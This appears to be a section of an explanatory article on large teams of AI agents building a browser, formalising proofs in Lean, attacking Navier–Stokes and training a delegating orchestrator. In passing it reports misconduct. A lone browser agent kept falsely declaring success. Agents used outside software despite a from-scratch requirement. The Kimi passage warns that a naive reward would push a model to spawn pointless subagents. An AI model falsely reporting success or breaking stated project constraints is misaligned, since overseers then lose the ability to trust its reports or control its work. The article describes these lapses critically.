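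In the final design, planners write no code. A planner with too large an area starts subplanners for parts of it, and subplanners can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code, and doesn't communicate with other agents while working. When it finishes, it writes the planner one handoff note covering what it did, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the plan. This is close to Ought's tree of questions, except that every agent can also read the latest code.

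Lin tested the system by having it build a web browser. The system ran for a week, made 10 million tool calls and peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. Lin writes that most runs peaked at several hundred agents, but he said in an interview quoted by Willison that the browser run peaked at about 2,000.

Checking every piece of work added its own overhead. At first Lin required each commit to be free of errors. A single typo could then stop everybody, and agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way, as the compiler's agents did with Linux. Lin also had an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the work, and hundreds of workers queued behind it. Removing the integrator and tolerating a small, steady number of errors made the system faster, but someone has to clean up a copy of the code before each release.

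### Using a theorem without reading its proof

Mathematical proofs can be tested more strictly, because a computer checks every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. To use a theorem, an agent needs only its statement and the definitions in it, since nothing built on the theorem depends on how it was proved. In terms of the data processing inequality, the statement is a short message that loses no information the agent needs.

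Anthropic relied on this for the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days in August 2026. The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and work from those attempts makes up only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a "unified tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs". Each entry is a theorem statement, with a proof added once the system accepts one. Agents consult the tree to choose what to prove next and search plain-English descriptions to see whether a result already exists.

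The finished proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 440 lines per theorem. An agent building on a theorem can skip nearly all of its lines. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems in total, so fewer than 3% went unused. That figure doesn't include failed attempts, or theorems that the proof uses but doesn't need.

Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues at Meta had earlier used 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents to translate a 500-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean (*Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). They first tried one agent that wrote all the statements and started a helper for each proof, but it ran short of context on anything longer than a preprint or a chapter. In the version that worked, some agents wrote the statements for a chapter with the proofs left blank, and others filled in the proofs. Agents reported problems in short text files that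 any agent could pick up. The project took a week and cost about $100,000, or roughly $300 for each of the book's 340 main theorems and definitions.

Lean doesn't check whether a statement matches the one in the book, so two reviewers read every change, one to compare the mathematics with the source and one to assess the code. Lean also accepts correct theorems that nobody needs, and the agents produced a lot of them for part of the week, until Gloeckle and colleagues changed the instructions. As at Cursor, all finished work passed through one queue. Some changes waited so long that they no longer fitted the current code, and agents had to redo them.

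### Ten thousand agents on one equation

In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives only an outline of how the company organised the agents. It sorted them into groups, and agents could communicate within their own group but not with other groups. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.

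A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts. A group given one of these prompts found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

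The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If most of the messages came from the 10,000 agents in the winning group, each sent about three an hour. That is a low rate, but the overhead also depends on how many agents read each message. If an average message had 500 tokens and went to all 10,000 agents, reading every message once would take 13.5 trillion tokens, about a hundred times what the agents wrote. OpenAI doesn't report how many tokens the agents read, or explain how the agents in a group divided the work or checked each other's partial results.

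It is therefore unclear how much a proof checker helped during the search. The agents also had a good starting point. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the proof relies heavily on a method that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years.

### What the checks miss

A test can replace a message between agents only if it covers the message's content. The C compiler passes 99% of most test suites, but the programs it compiles with every optimisation on run less efficiently than GCC's with every optimisation off. One stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs requires code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it calls GCC for that stage. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini found that the project had nearly reached the limits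 of the model. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) discusses a generally positive review of the code by the compiler designer Chris Lattner. One point Willison takes from the review is that design and stewardship matter more once agents do the implementation.

The instructions for Cursor's browser had similar gaps. Agents told to implement the official web standards went deep into obscure features because the instructions didn't say which features mattered. Nobody told them how fast the browser should be, so they neglected speed until Lin added explicit requirements and time limits. They pulled in outside software although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch, and the structure of an early version could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames the initial instructions for all of these problems. The question about electric buses had the same omissions, but here they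 affected the work of hundreds of agents.

People may need to check only a tiny part of a finished proof. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and that outside mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers a day after its release. They had to make sure that the opening statement correctly states the hypothesis, but nobody had to read the rest.

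Most research has no such checker. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave swarms of coding agents short descriptions of research areas and told them to keep making useful progress. Within weeks the agents had written a large body of notes, draft papers and proofs in five areas, and had proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major error in what they checked, and a proof assistant confirmed several results. But they estimate that reviewing everything would take them months. The agents' parallel work has to wait for two people to review it, and they need context that they would not need if a test could check the work.

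### Large totals without a comparison

| Project | Reported by | Agents | Time | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Carlini | 16 at once | 2 weeks | 100,000 lines | Just under $20,000 |
| Web browser | Lin | Hundreds at once | About a week | Over 1 million lines | Trillions of tokens |
| Textbook in Lean | Gloeckle and colleagues | 30,000 in total | 1 week | 130,000 lines | About $100,000 |
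| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Anthropic | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million lines | 6 billion output tokens |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | About 10,000 at once | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | A proof | Several million dollars |

The cost figures come from the developers, and the Navier–Stokes figure is an estimate that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave to Quanta. None of the five projects ran a single agent on the same job with the same budget, so we can't tell how much of their spending was overhead. Lin started with one agent, which lost track of the browser project and kept declaring success, but it ran on a different model from the later teams. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that one agent would take too long. That is a good reason to use a team, but the team may still have used more tokens than necessary.

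A small physics project, *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), has a more useful design because it separates the effect of sharing from the effect of running more agents. It compares 18 agents that share a message board with isolated agents doing the same search for materials with unusual electronic properties. Their instructions are identical except for the passages about sharing. Agents in the swarm must read the others' open hypotheses before starting on a new family of materials, and about one post in five should criticise another agent's claim.

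### Training a model to delegate

The Chinese company Moonshot compared its team of agents with a single agent. Its report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training an orchestrator model to decide when to start subagents and what to give them. The subagents stay fixed during this training, because if they changed too, the developers couldn't tell whether a wrong answer came from how the orchestrator split the task or from a subagent's work.

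The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

λ<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> × r<sub>finish</sub> + r<sub>perf</sub>

The first term rewards starting subagents, because otherwise the model tends to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage it to start dozens of pointless subagents, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The last term scores the final result. The weights on the first two terms, λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub>, shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the score for the final result.

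Moonshot sets its limit on work in critical steps, which measure how long a job takes when subagents run side by side. Each stage counts as the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. For example, if the orchestrator takes one step to start five subagents, and four of them need 5 steps while the fifth needs 20, the stage counts as 21 critical steps, although the agents took 41 steps in total. Dividing the same work evenly, with 8 steps for each subagent, reduces the count to 9. Adding a sixth subagent helps only if it shortens the longest job.

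| Test | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (obscure facts on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test for swarms | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster, and the speedup grew with the target score. But critical steps don't count the tokens that the other subagents use, so these comparisons don't hold the token budget equal. Moonshot also designed its own test to reward splitting. On BrowseComp, a single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9, which reduces the team's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. Most of the gain there seems to come from fresh context, as Anchan and Sen's model would predict.

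The K2.5 version could run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, an average of 15 steps each if it used them all. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page now gives limits of 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, or about 13 each, so the system has grown by adding subagents, not by giving each one more steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls Kimi the most openly documented industrial example of this kind of training, but notes that Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to reproduce it.
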